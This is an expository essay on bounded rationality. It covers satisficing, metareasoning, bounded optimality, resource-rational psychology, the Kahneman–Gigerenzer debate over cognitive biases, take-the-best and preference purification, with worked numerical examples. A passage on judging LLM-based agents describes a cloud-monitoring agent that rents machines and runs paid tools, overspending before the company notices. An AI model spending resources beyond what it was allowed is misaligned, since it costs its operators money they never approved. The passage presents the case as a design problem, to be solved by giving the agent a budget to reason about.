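So satisficing is sometimes the best possible policy. In *Resource-rational analysis*, the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) cite a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that shows this for certain problems in which gathering information takes resources. But the tenant had to know how the quality of flats varies to calculate the level of 80. Someone new to the city has to set the level some other way, and a bad choice can make satisficing much worse than it needs to be.

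Russell and Subramanian also object that, even where we can calculate the best aspiration level, the theory assumes the agent searches until something is good enough. A different way of choosing might do better, such as asking a friend who knows the neighbourhood, but we can't discover this by adjusting the aspiration level.

Satisficing has an advantage for a chooser with several goals. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1998 that such a chooser sets a separate aspiration level for each goal and raises or lowers the levels depending on what is available. A tenant could then set a maximum rent and a maximum journey to work without deciding how many pounds a minute of travel is worth, which expected utility theory would require.

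### Counting the cost of thought

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary or "type I" rationality, which means maximising expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which means maximising it after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. By the type II standard, Savage's bettor should leave the remote digit of π alone if computing it would take more effort than the prize is worth. Some methods that look defective may also be sensible. Tversky suggested in 1969 that a way of choosing that sometimes violates transitivity could be better than one that never does, once we count the effort each requires.

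A limited reasoner has to work out how much thinking is worthwhile. Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel. If she stops for a minute to think about the traffic, she might save five minutes on the road. To find out whether the minute is worth taking, she has to estimate how likely she is to change her mind and how much time that would save. This estimate takes time too, so she ought to decide how much time to give it, and that decision also takes time. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* that deciding how to use limited resources is a further decision problem, which the agent has to solve with the same limited resources.

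Computer scientists call reasoning about one's own reasoning "metareasoning". They treat each computation as an action, and weigh how much it can be expected to improve the final choice against its drawbacks, mainly the time it takes. Russell and Subramanian call an agent metalevel rational if, for each decision, it carries out the best possible combination of computations and action. This is how they interpret Good's type II rationality.

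No agent can fully meet this standard either. In chess with a time limit per move, a metalevel rational program examines whichever lines of play lead it to the best move before time runs out. But finding those lines may take far more analysis than the limit allows. Choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for deciding what a chess program should examine, but it was far from optimal. A standard that applies to one decision at a time can't justify settling for such a rule.

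In practice, programmers stop the regress with a rough rule. A chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, so that it always has a move ready when its time is up. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe similar shortcuts in software that automatically chooses a machine-learning method for a dataset. Trying out a method takes a lot of computing time, so one such program, auto-sklearn, starts with methods that have worked well on earlier datasets. Another, ML-Plan, calculates when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. These shortcuts help, but Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that the existing tools use their time in a provably optimal way.

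### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to look for the best program instead of the best action or the best series of computations. They call an agent bounded optimal if it runs a program l* such that

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), where l ranges over the programs that M can run.

Here M is the machine and E is the set of environments it might face, with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments, and "argmax" picks out the program with the highest value.

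The definition of a perfectly rational agent has the same form, but the maximum is over all possible ways of responding to observations, including those that no program could produce in time. A bounded-optimal agent is compared only with other programs that its machine can run. The formula has no separate term for time spent thinking because the world keeps changing while the program runs, so delay already affects V. The calculatively rational chess program of the previous section would lose on time, and these losses would lower its V.

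This also stops the regress. A program may include instructions for deciding how long to think, and the time they take already affects its value. A program that spends half a second on this counts as better than its rivals only if it does better overall. The agent just runs the program, so it doesn't have to justify each deliberation with another one.

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them must be the best. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these would have the best expected results in tournament chess, though they don't identify which.

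They do find the best program in some simpler cases. Suppose an agent has three decision rules. The fastest takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the next takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the agent knows its deadline, it should run the best rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slowest rule has only a 0.3 chance of finishing, so it earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second rule earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three rules does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest rule needs 3.5 seconds and earns 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, which is the most that any sequence can earn. So the best program depends on the machine as well as the problem.

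Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters arriving at irregular intervals. The best program ran a quick recogniser first and then slower, more accurate ones until the next letter came. At about six letters a minute, it did about 7% better than the best single recogniser, with no extra computing power. These proofs and simulations cover only agents that work through a list of ready-made rules. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a wider range of programs.

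### Applying the standard to people

Lieder (2020) adapts bounded optimality to psychology. He redefines human rationality as reasoning and deciding by the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited time and computing resources, and he calls this resource rationality. For a single decision, Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic h* roughly as

h* = argmax (expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of running h), where h ranges over the heuristics the brain can run.

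The cost is an opportunity cost, meaning what the person could have gained by using the same time and attention for something else.

To apply this definition, a psychologist first specifies the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, then assumes a set of basic mental operations and the time and effort each takes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists some of the relevant limits. George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, later work has put the number as low as four, and people can visually track only four or five moving objects at once. The psychologist then derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against time and effort, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

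For example, suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is better. They can imagine how things might turn out, and each mental sample points to the better option with probability 0.7. They go with the majority of their samples, or guess if they have none. Each decision takes 20 seconds, plus 3 seconds per sample. With three samples, the majority is right if all three point to the better option (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total probability of 0.784. The results for different numbers of samples are as follows.

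| Samples | Chance of a right choice | Seconds per decision | Right choices per minute | Right minus wrong choices per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 23 | 1.83 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 29 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 35 | 1.43 | 1.16 |

If a right choice scores 1 and a wrong choice scores 0, taking one sample is best. Someone who takes five samples makes fewer mistakes but gets fewer decisions right per minute. If a wrong choice scores −1, as in the last column, taking three samples is best. Hurrying also helps only when there is another decision to move on to. Someone who has only one decision to make, and nothing else to do, should take more samples.

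*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) used a similar analysis to explain a puzzle about human judgement. In a 2006 experiment, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the Bayesian prediction based on actual baking times. But individual answers varied about as much as a Bayesian would expect the baking times themselves to vary, as if each person had thought of one or a few cakes and based their answer on those. Michael Mozer and colleagues objected in 2008 that someone who relies on two samples isn't really reasoning as a Bayesian.

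Vul and colleagues replied that a good Bayesian might take very few samples when each one takes time or effort. Their model is like predicting the next toss of a bent coin after some practice tosses, where each practice toss is a sample. If every degree of bend is equally likely, someone who knows exactly how the coin is bent is right 75% of the time. By their formula, someone who has seen one practice toss is right about 67% of the time, and three tosses raise this to 70%. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement.

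When a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best as long as acting on a decision takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. The best number of samples is nearly the same for reasoners that stop as soon as enough samples agree. This makes deciding on one sample look much less foolish, but it doesn't show that people choose the number of samples for this reason. The analysis also assumes the relative times and the ability to draw samples from the right distribution. Drawing such samples can itself be intractable once there is evidence to take into account, as with the Bayesian networks in the previous section.

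### Stopping near the anchor

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates of a number to stay too close to a starting value. Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman proposed a resource-rational explanation in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018). In their model, a person begins at the anchor and makes a series of adjustments, each of which takes time. Early adjustments remove more error than later ones, so eventually another adjustment isn't worth the time, and the person stops with an estimate that is still biased towards the anchor.

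Suppose a person's starting value is 16 too low and each adjustment halves the error. If the time one adjustment takes is worth as much as avoiding 3 units of error, the first two are worth making, since they reduce the error by 8 and 4. A third would reduce it by only 2, so the person should stop while the estimate is still 4 too low. If time were half as valuable, the third adjustment would be worth making too, and the error would fall to 2. The model therefore predicts that people adjust less when their time is more valuable and more when errors matter more.

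The same four researchers tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018). They controlled what participants knew about the quantities they had to estimate, and varied the penalties for time and error separately. Participants could spend as long as they liked on an estimate. In two experiments, they adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This held whether they came up with the starting value themselves or the experimenters supplied it.

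These results count against the view that anchoring is a defect that incentives can't affect. They are weaker evidence that people stop at the optimal point, because anyone who simply tries harder when more is at stake would show the same pattern.

### Costs chosen after the fact

A critic can object that a psychologist who is free to choose how much time or effort thinking is assumed to take can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the sampling example, three samples are best if each takes 1 second, one is best if it takes 3 seconds, and guessing is best if a sample takes 10 seconds. So if people use three samples, the psychologist can conclude that each sample takes 1 second and that people are behaving optimally. Lieder and Griffiths' procedure allows this, because it includes revising the assumed time or effort when a prediction fails.

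One way to prevent this is to fix the costs before looking at the behaviour. The anchoring experiments partly did this, because the researchers set the penalties for time and errors. A modeller can also use costs estimated from one task to predict behaviour in another.

Some resource-rational predictions have failed. Lieder and Griffiths describe research on quick perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. In the standard model, a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one answer over the other and responds when the total reaches a threshold. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated in 2006 which threshold earns the most reward per minute. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen found in 2014 that people wait for more evidence than this optimum requires. One could still defend the theory by proposing that people place some extra value on being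 right, but that is a new hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present their approach as a method for finding out how the mind works rather than a new standard for judging it. This makes the approach easier to defend, but a model's success then doesn't by itself show that people reason well. If the model's assumptions about the time and effort of thinking are wrong, a procedure that looks optimal may be wasteful.

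### Finding the best program

Another objection is that finding the best program for a limited machine may itself be intractable. Bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists, but not that anyone can find it among 2^(2^26) candidates. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to do this search themselves. They believe evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced good procedures for most decisions.

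The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have argued that this kind of reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because a problem that is intractable for conscious thought is also intractable for evolution and learning, which have limited time too. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), Maria Otworowska, van Rooij and others applied the argument to theories on which the mind has a toolbox of simple heuristics suited to its environment. They proved that the general problem of assembling a toolbox to fit a given environment is intractable, even though each heuristic may be quick to use.

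Like the hardness results for Bayesian networks, this proof concerns the general problem, and the environments in which humans evolved may have been easier than the worst case. Evolution also doesn't need to find the best possible mind, because an animal's way of deciding only has to work better than those of its competitors. But then we have no guarantee that the result is close to optimal.

Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this. They define the optimum by the limited information a person has from experience and ancestry, rather than by the true environment. They also expect people to fall short of even this optimum, and suggest that a mind may need heuristics for choosing its heuristics. Their remaining claim, that human thinking makes fairly good use of its resources, is more plausible but harder to test.

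Russell and Subramanian respond to this difficulty by relaxing the standard. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it do at least as well as any other program on the original machine, on all sufficiently complex problems. For example, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can run programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. The early runs waste time, but because the deadlines double, a machine four times as fast makes up for this. This standard is much easier to meet than finding the single best program, and a designer can prove that a program meets it.

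### Learning whose advice to follow

Another approach is to set conditions that a program can meet by learning from its decisions. The logical inductor in the previous section learns credences about mathematical claims but doesn't make decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a theory for an agent that does. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems, which may include bets on digits of π or games against opponents that can predict it.

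The agent considers efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts a reward for taking it. Roughly, the agent counts as rational if it tests each hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose options yield the high rewards predicted.

Suppose that every day the agent can take either 15 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a particular remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis might recommend the ticket and predict a return of 50 cents a day. When the agent tests it, the tickets pay only about 10 cents on average, so the agent has reason to reject it. A hypothesis that recommends the sure money and predicts 15 cents is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if no efficient method can predict the digits, their agents learn to value such tickets at their average payout. Savage's bettor could therefore learn what the bet is worth without computing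 the digit or claiming to be certain of it.

The theory also applies when the environment contains a prediction of what the agent will do, a case that causes contradictions if the agent is logically omniscient. But its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't limit how badly the agent does in its first thousand decisions. They also help little with a decision someone faces only once, such as whether to emigrate.

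### Judging artificial agents

Bounded rationality has recently come up as a standard for software agents built on large language models. These programs receive a goal in ordinary language and choose their own steps and tools. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Foster (2026) draws on Simon to explain what correct behaviour would mean for such an agent, and suggests judging its decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had when it made them. Programmers usually ask whether a program's output is right and treat the resources it used as a separate matter.

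Foster gives the example of an agent that monitors a company's cloud computers. When it notices something unusual, it may rent more machines and run diagnostic tools that charge for each use, and the company may discover the cost only after the agent has overspent. An operating system can shut down a program that exceeds a fixed limit, but by then the money has been spent. Foster would give the agent a budget to reason about, so that it would have to count, in Good's terms, the cost of its own deliberation. It could spend more on an important goal, and simplify its approach or ask for more resources as the budget ran low.

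Foster expects an agent to make reasonable decisions and find adequate solutions within its budget, but he offers no formula for how well it should do. Like satisficing, his standard leaves open how good is good enough. Russell and Subramanian's formula would answer that question by comparing the agent with the best program its machine could run. But to use the formula, the designers have to list the environments the agent might face and give each a probability. Foster's agents work in open environments, where the designers have no complete model of what the agent will encounter.

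## Are human biases errors?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgements from some norm, such as the probability axioms. It is an error only if the norm applies to the question people are answering and another way of judging would serve them better. Psychologists have argued for decades about how many known biases meet both conditions, chiefly Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on one side and Gerd Gigerenzer on the other.

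Kahneman and Tversky began the heuristics-and-biases programme around 1970. They proposed that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one. Someone judging how common suicide is may go by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). Someone judging how likely a quiet, tidy man is to be a librarian may go by how closely he resembles their picture of a librarian (the representativeness heuristic). In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) say that such heuristics are often useful. They study the errors to learn how people make judgements, much as vision researchers study illusions to learn how people see. For example, a mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, which is evidence that people use haze to judge distance.

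Gigerenzer treats each fast-and-frugal heuristic as an exact procedure and asks which environments it works in. He calls the fit between a heuristic and its environment ecological rationality. One such heuristic lets a baseball player catch a high ball without calculating its path, by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pilots who landed a crippled airliner on the Hudson River used the same rule to work out that they couldn't reach a runway.

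Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, complains that Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics can explain almost any result. A psychologist can say that people give base rates too little weight because of representativeness, or too much because of anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky's best answer is an experiment in which people read a personality sketch. One group ranked occupations by how well the person fitted the stereotype of each, and another ranked them by how likely the person was to have each one. The two rankings were nearly identical. The second group made little use of how common each occupation was, even when the experimenters warned them that such sketches were poor predictors. This is good evidence that people were judging resemblance, though it doesn't show how they judge it.

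### Linda the bank teller

The best-known test case is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Readers must judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

- Linda is a bank teller.
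- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

About 85% of people chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. If the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05, and the probability that she is a feminist given that she is a bank teller is 0.9, the probability that she is both is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Psychologists call the majority's answer the conjunction fallacy.

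One reply is that the experimenters applied the wrong norm. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most so-called errors of this kind don't violate probability theory. Frequentist statisticians hold that a probability is a long-run frequency, so a single event, such as Linda's being a bank teller, doesn't have one. But this defence excuses too much, because it implies that someone who is 0.7 confident of rain tomorrow and 0.5 confident of no rain is also making no mistake.

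The defence also covers only some of the biases. Kahneman and Tversky say that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involve the probabilities of single events, while Gigerenzer counted five out of thirteen. Other biases in the article concern quantities that anyone can look up, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations.

A more modest reply is to accept the probability axioms but question how the experimenters applied them. The answer of 0.41 in the taxi-cab problem, for example, depends on the witness being as accurate on the street, where Blue cabs are rare, as in a test where half the cabs were Blue. Gigerenzer (2001) calls norms "content-blind" when researchers impose them without analysing the particular problem.

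### Answering another question

People may also reason well about a different problem from the one the experimenter intended. Gigerenzer notes that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that listeners infer a speaker's meaning from context. In studies of how people read the Linda problem, about 20 to 50% took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. On that reading, the first option has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the second is more probable. Another 10 to 20% read the second option as "if Linda is a bank teller, she is active in the feminist movement", which can also be more probable than the first.

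Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out such readings with a bet. Players chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up on consecutive rolls during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Two of the choices were RGRRR and GRGRRR. Most people preferred the second, which contains more green and so looks more typical of the die. But the second is the first with a G in front, so whenever it comes up, the first does too. Because the players knew what they needed to win, it is hard to attribute their choice of the worse bet to how they understood the word "probable".

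In 2009, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren used coin tosses to make a stronger case for misunderstanding. People tend to think that a fair coin is more likely to produce HHHT than HHHH. In four tosses, each has a probability of 1/16. But people usually see such patterns inside longer series, where HHHT is more likely to appear at least once. Of the 32 equally likely results of five tosses, four contain HHHT (HHHTH, HHHTT, HHHHT and THHHT) and only three contain HHHH (HHHHT, THHHH and HHHHH). Each pattern occurs four times in total, but two of the occurrences of HHHH overlap in HHHHH. In a series of 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75%, compared with 48% for HHHH.

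Someone who has watched many short series therefore has good reason to think that HHHT turns up more often. This doesn't justify the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. After three heads, the next toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails, and a gambler who accepts worse odds to bet on tails will lose money on average.

### Counting people instead of probabilities

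Many biases shrink when experimenters replace probabilities with counts. In the Linda problem, they can ask how many of 200 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. Someone who answers 10 to the first question can see that the feminist bank tellers must be among those 10. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that asking about frequencies reduced the share of people who committed the conjunction fallacy from 77% to 27%.

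Counts also make Bayes' rule easier to apply. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 women have a disease, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive then has an 8 in 103 chance, or about 8%, of having the disease. With percentages, she would have to multiply 1% by 80% and 99% by 9.6%, then divide the first result by the sum of both. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that using counts roughly tripled the proportion of people who reasoned according to Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer attributes this to people being used to learning frequencies one case at a time, and to the calculation taking fewer steps.

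Kahneman and Tversky reply that they discovered the effect of frequencies on the Linda problem themselves, and that people also make systematic errors about frequencies. In 1983 they asked how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" would appear in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. When they asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, the median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of. Gigerenzer rightly objects that someone who meets the two questions at different times isn't contradicting themselves, but at least one of the estimates must still be badly wrong.

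Experience doesn't always correct such errors either. In a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients, of whom 25% had one disease and 75% another, and learned after each diagnosis whether it was right. If a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with the rare disease and 20% of those with the common one, then among 100 patients, 15 with each disease have the symptom, so half the people with the symptom have the rare disease. Participants estimated such frequencies as if the two diseases were equally common, which here would give 75%.

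Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, and Kahneman later tested frequency formats together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported the results in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001). Frequencies alone did not eliminate the conjunction fallacy. It disappeared when the experimenters both used Hertwig's clearer wording and removed the unrelated questions between the two test questions. The two sides still interpreted the results differently.

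The two programmes disagree less about the data than their rhetoric suggests. Gigerenzer denies having claimed that all frequency judgements are accurate, and says his models predict when they will be. Kahneman and Tversky accept that people usually give base rates some weight, though too little. People's success with frequency formats shows that they can reason better than the original experiments suggested, and that doctors should explain risks in counts. But the original answers were still wrong, just as a pupil who gets a sum wrong on paper has made a mistake even if they can do it with counters.

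### How a biased estimate can be more accurate

Gigerenzer's best argument goes further than any of these replies. Even when a procedure is biased in the strict statistical sense, it may predict better than an unbiased one. Statistical bias is the average gap between an estimator's output and the true value. Variance measures how widely the outputs scatter around their own average from one sample to the next. The two contribute to the estimator's error as follows:

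Expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the error that no method can remove, because what we are predicting varies unpredictably. If we are estimating a fixed quantity, the noise is zero.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2, and we have a single reading from an instrument that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 3. If we report the reading as it is, the bias is 0 and the variance is 3² = 9, so the expected squared error is 9. If we always report half the reading, our reports average 1, which is 1 too low, and their standard deviation falls to 1.5. The expected squared error is then 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, so the biased method is much more accurate.

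If the true value is 10 instead, halving makes our reports 5 too low on average, and the error is 25 + 2.25 = 27.25, about three times the error of the unhalved reading. Halving helps only when the true value is within about 5.2 of zero, so its benefit depends on the environment. It also depends on how much data we have. The average of nine readings has a standard deviation of only 1, so when the true value is 2, reporting the average gives an error of 1, while reporting half of it gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

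In 2009 Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used the bias-variance trade-off to argue that a mind that must learn from few examples can do better with a set of biased, specialised heuristics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the formula behind the trade-off applies to squared error. When an answer is either right or wrong, bias and variance do not add up in the same way, though a flexible method can still fit chance patterns in a small sample too closely.

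### Take-the-best

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, is a heuristic for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has a larger population. It relies on cues, which are facts that may be true of one city and not the other. A cue's validity is the proportion of pairs in which it points to the right city, leaving out pairs in which it points to neither. A cue that is right about four pairs and wrong about one has a validity of 0.8.

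1. Compare the cities on the cue with the highest validity.
2. If the cue is true of only one city, stop and choose that city.
3. If the cue doesn't distinguish them, move on to the cue with the next highest validity.
4. If no cue distinguishes them, guess.

Suppose the cues, in order, are whether a city is the national capital, has a top-division football team and has a university. Neither city is the capital, but only the first has a top-division team, so take-the-best chooses the first city without checking for a university. It would make the same choice even if the second city had a university, an airport and a stock exchange.

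Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the take-the-best heuristic in 1999 on 20 datasets, with subjects ranging from house prices to how long mammals sleep. They compared it mainly with linear regression, which gives every cue a weight and accounts for overlap between cues. On the data used to fit both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, even though take-the-best used fewer than three cues on average. Regression's weights had been fitted partly to accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting.

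Later work weakened the case for take-the-best. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the house-price data, which covered 22 houses and ten cues such as living space and number of bedrooms. Take-the-best did better than regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses, but worse when they learned from 100. Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that standard machine-learning methods, which the original contest had left out, performed about as well as take-the-best.

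Chater and colleagues also doubted that take-the-best describes how people think. Stopping early saves time if the brain checks cues one after another, but not if it processes them all at once. People also have to learn how valid every cue is and rank them before they can use the heuristic. The average of fewer than three cues per decision doesn't count this work.

Investors face a similar problem when they decide how to divide money among assets. In theory, they should choose the portfolio with the best balance of risk and expected return. With 25 assets, this requires estimating 350 numbers from past prices: 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how each pair of assets moves together. An investor using the 1/N rule needs none of these estimates and puts an equal share into each asset. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this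 rule with 14 more sophisticated models on seven datasets, and none consistently did better. They calculated that, with assets resembling the American stock market, the standard optimising method would need about 250 years of data to beat the 1/N rule with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. The rule still depends on a sensible list of assets, since an investor who lists the same fund twice puts twice as much into it.

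### What an ideal reasoner would do with the same data

These results may seem to show that a reasoner who uses all the evidence can know too much. Parpart and colleagues argue that the full-information methods lose because they lack suitable prior expectations. The instrument shows why. Suppose that before taking a reading, we expect the true value to be near zero, and our credences form a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, our best estimate after one reading is

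reading × s² / (s² + 9)

where 9 is the variance of the instrument. If s is 3, this is exactly half the reading, so the biased rule is Bayesian inference with a particular prior. If s is enormous, the prior has no influence and we report the reading as it is. As s approaches zero, the prior becomes infinitely strong and we ignore the reading.

With nine readings, the variance of their average is 1, so the reasoner whose s is 3 multiplies the average by 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. When the true value is 2, the expected squared error is 0.2² + 0.9² = 0.85, which is lower than reporting the average unchanged (which gave 1) or halving it (which gave 1.25). Someone who follows Bayes' rule relies less on the prior as data accumulate, while a fixed heuristic stays equally biased.

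Parpart and colleagues proved a similar result for tallying, a heuristic that weights all cues equally and chooses the option with more cues in its favour. They began with regression and added a prior on which each cue's weight is probably small but its direction is known. As this prior becomes stronger, the estimated weights shrink towards zero and become more equal. Only their relative sizes matter for choosing between two options, so in the limit the method is the same as tallying. A different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues overlap, leads to take-the-best.

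They then tried priors of every strength on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest. Priors of intermediate strength beat both regression and the heuristics on all of them. So a perfectly rational agent with a suitable prior would lose nothing by looking at every cue. I. J. Good argued more generally in 1967 that an agent with precise credences, deciding alone, can't expect to do worse by looking at free information, because it can always make the choice it would have made without it.

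People may not know which prior suits their environment, and using it may take too much computation. Someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but has a badly chosen prior can predict worse than someone using the take-the-best heuristic. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses heuristics or a more sophisticated method that heuristics happen to resemble.

### False alarms

Accuracy may not be the only measure of a good judgement, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss argued that evolution should have biased people towards the less harmful mistakes, an idea they called error management theory. One of their examples is that men tend to overestimate how sexually interested women are in them. They suggested that missing a chance to reproduce reduced a man's reproductive success more than being rejected did.

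Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Fleeing does it 1 unit of harm, in lost feeding time, whether or not there is a predator. Staying does it 100 units of harm if there is a predator, because it gets caught, and none otherwise. If the probability of a predator is p, staying does 100p units of harm on average, so the animal should flee whenever p is above 1%. At a risk of 2%, it will flee 50 times for every real predator, and 49 of these will be false alarms. An animal that never fled would be wrong only once in 50 times, but that one mistake would do 100 units of harm, compared with 50 for the 50 flights.

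Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett objected in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) that this justifies cautious action, not false belief. The animal can accurately believe there is only a 2% chance of a predator in the grass and still flee because being caught is so bad, as expected utility theory recommends. Similarly, a man can correctly believe that a woman is probably not interested in him and still decide that asking her out is worth the risk. A false belief may also affect other decisions. An animal that was sure about the predator might abandon a good feeding ground for ever.

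The objection is decisive for an agent that keeps its credences separate from its utilities. A simpler mind may have only an alarm that goes off too easily, and making the alarm more sensitive may have been the easiest change for evolution. But it is unclear whether such an alarm counts as a belief. McKay and Dennett think unrealistically positive views of oneself, which may help with motivation, are a better candidate for false beliefs that evolution favoured.

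### Apparent errors, fair trade-offs and real mistakes

Some biases only look like errors. A person who takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist correctly answers the question as they understood it when they rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely. So does someone who says that HHHT is more likely than HHHH to appear at least once in 20 coin tosses. A few effects may be weak or may not exist. Several findings on social priming, the supposed influence of subtle cues on behaviour, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

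Other biases come from methods that work well overall, such as take-the-best in a small sample, a predator alarm that goes off too easily, or an adjustment from an anchor that stops when more thought isn't worth the time. The limits of short-term memory may work the same way. Yaakov Kareev showed that when two things are fairly strongly correlated, a sample of five to nine cases usually makes the correlation look stronger than it is, and so easier to notice. But people who rely on such samples also see more correlations that aren't there. Whether a method's benefits outweigh its errors depends on the environment, and a person can keep using a heuristic after moving to an environment where it works badly.

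Other choices are real mistakes, because people had a better option available and would have chosen it if they had seen the problem clearly. The players who bet on GRGRRR could have won more often by betting on RGRRR, which is shorter and no harder to remember. Most people in Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles gave up $10 by considering the two choices separately. Even when a good heuristic explains such a choice, the choice still leaves people with less money.

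## If the errors were removed, would coherent preferences remain?

The people who gave up $10 in Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles wanted more money, so it is clear how to correct their mistake. When someone has a settled preference like this, removing errors lets them act on it. But often a person's choices conflict and nothing about the person determines which one is mistaken. Removing the conflict then means giving them a preference they didn't have.

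### The inner rational agent

Behavioural welfare economists study how policies affect the well-being of people whose choices are inconsistent. They usually treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". In the best-known version, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), a bad decision is one people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

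Economists have also proposed ways to do this with statistics. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers don't fit expected utility theory. The doctor can use these answers to estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, remove both effects, and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility under the corrected preferences.

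Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, and mistakes arise in the shell through poor information, miscalculation or failure to carry out the agent's decisions. Economists who use this model give psychological explanations for these failures but not for the inner agent's reasoning. Kahneman had objected in 1996 that consistent choices need explaining as much as inconsistent ones.

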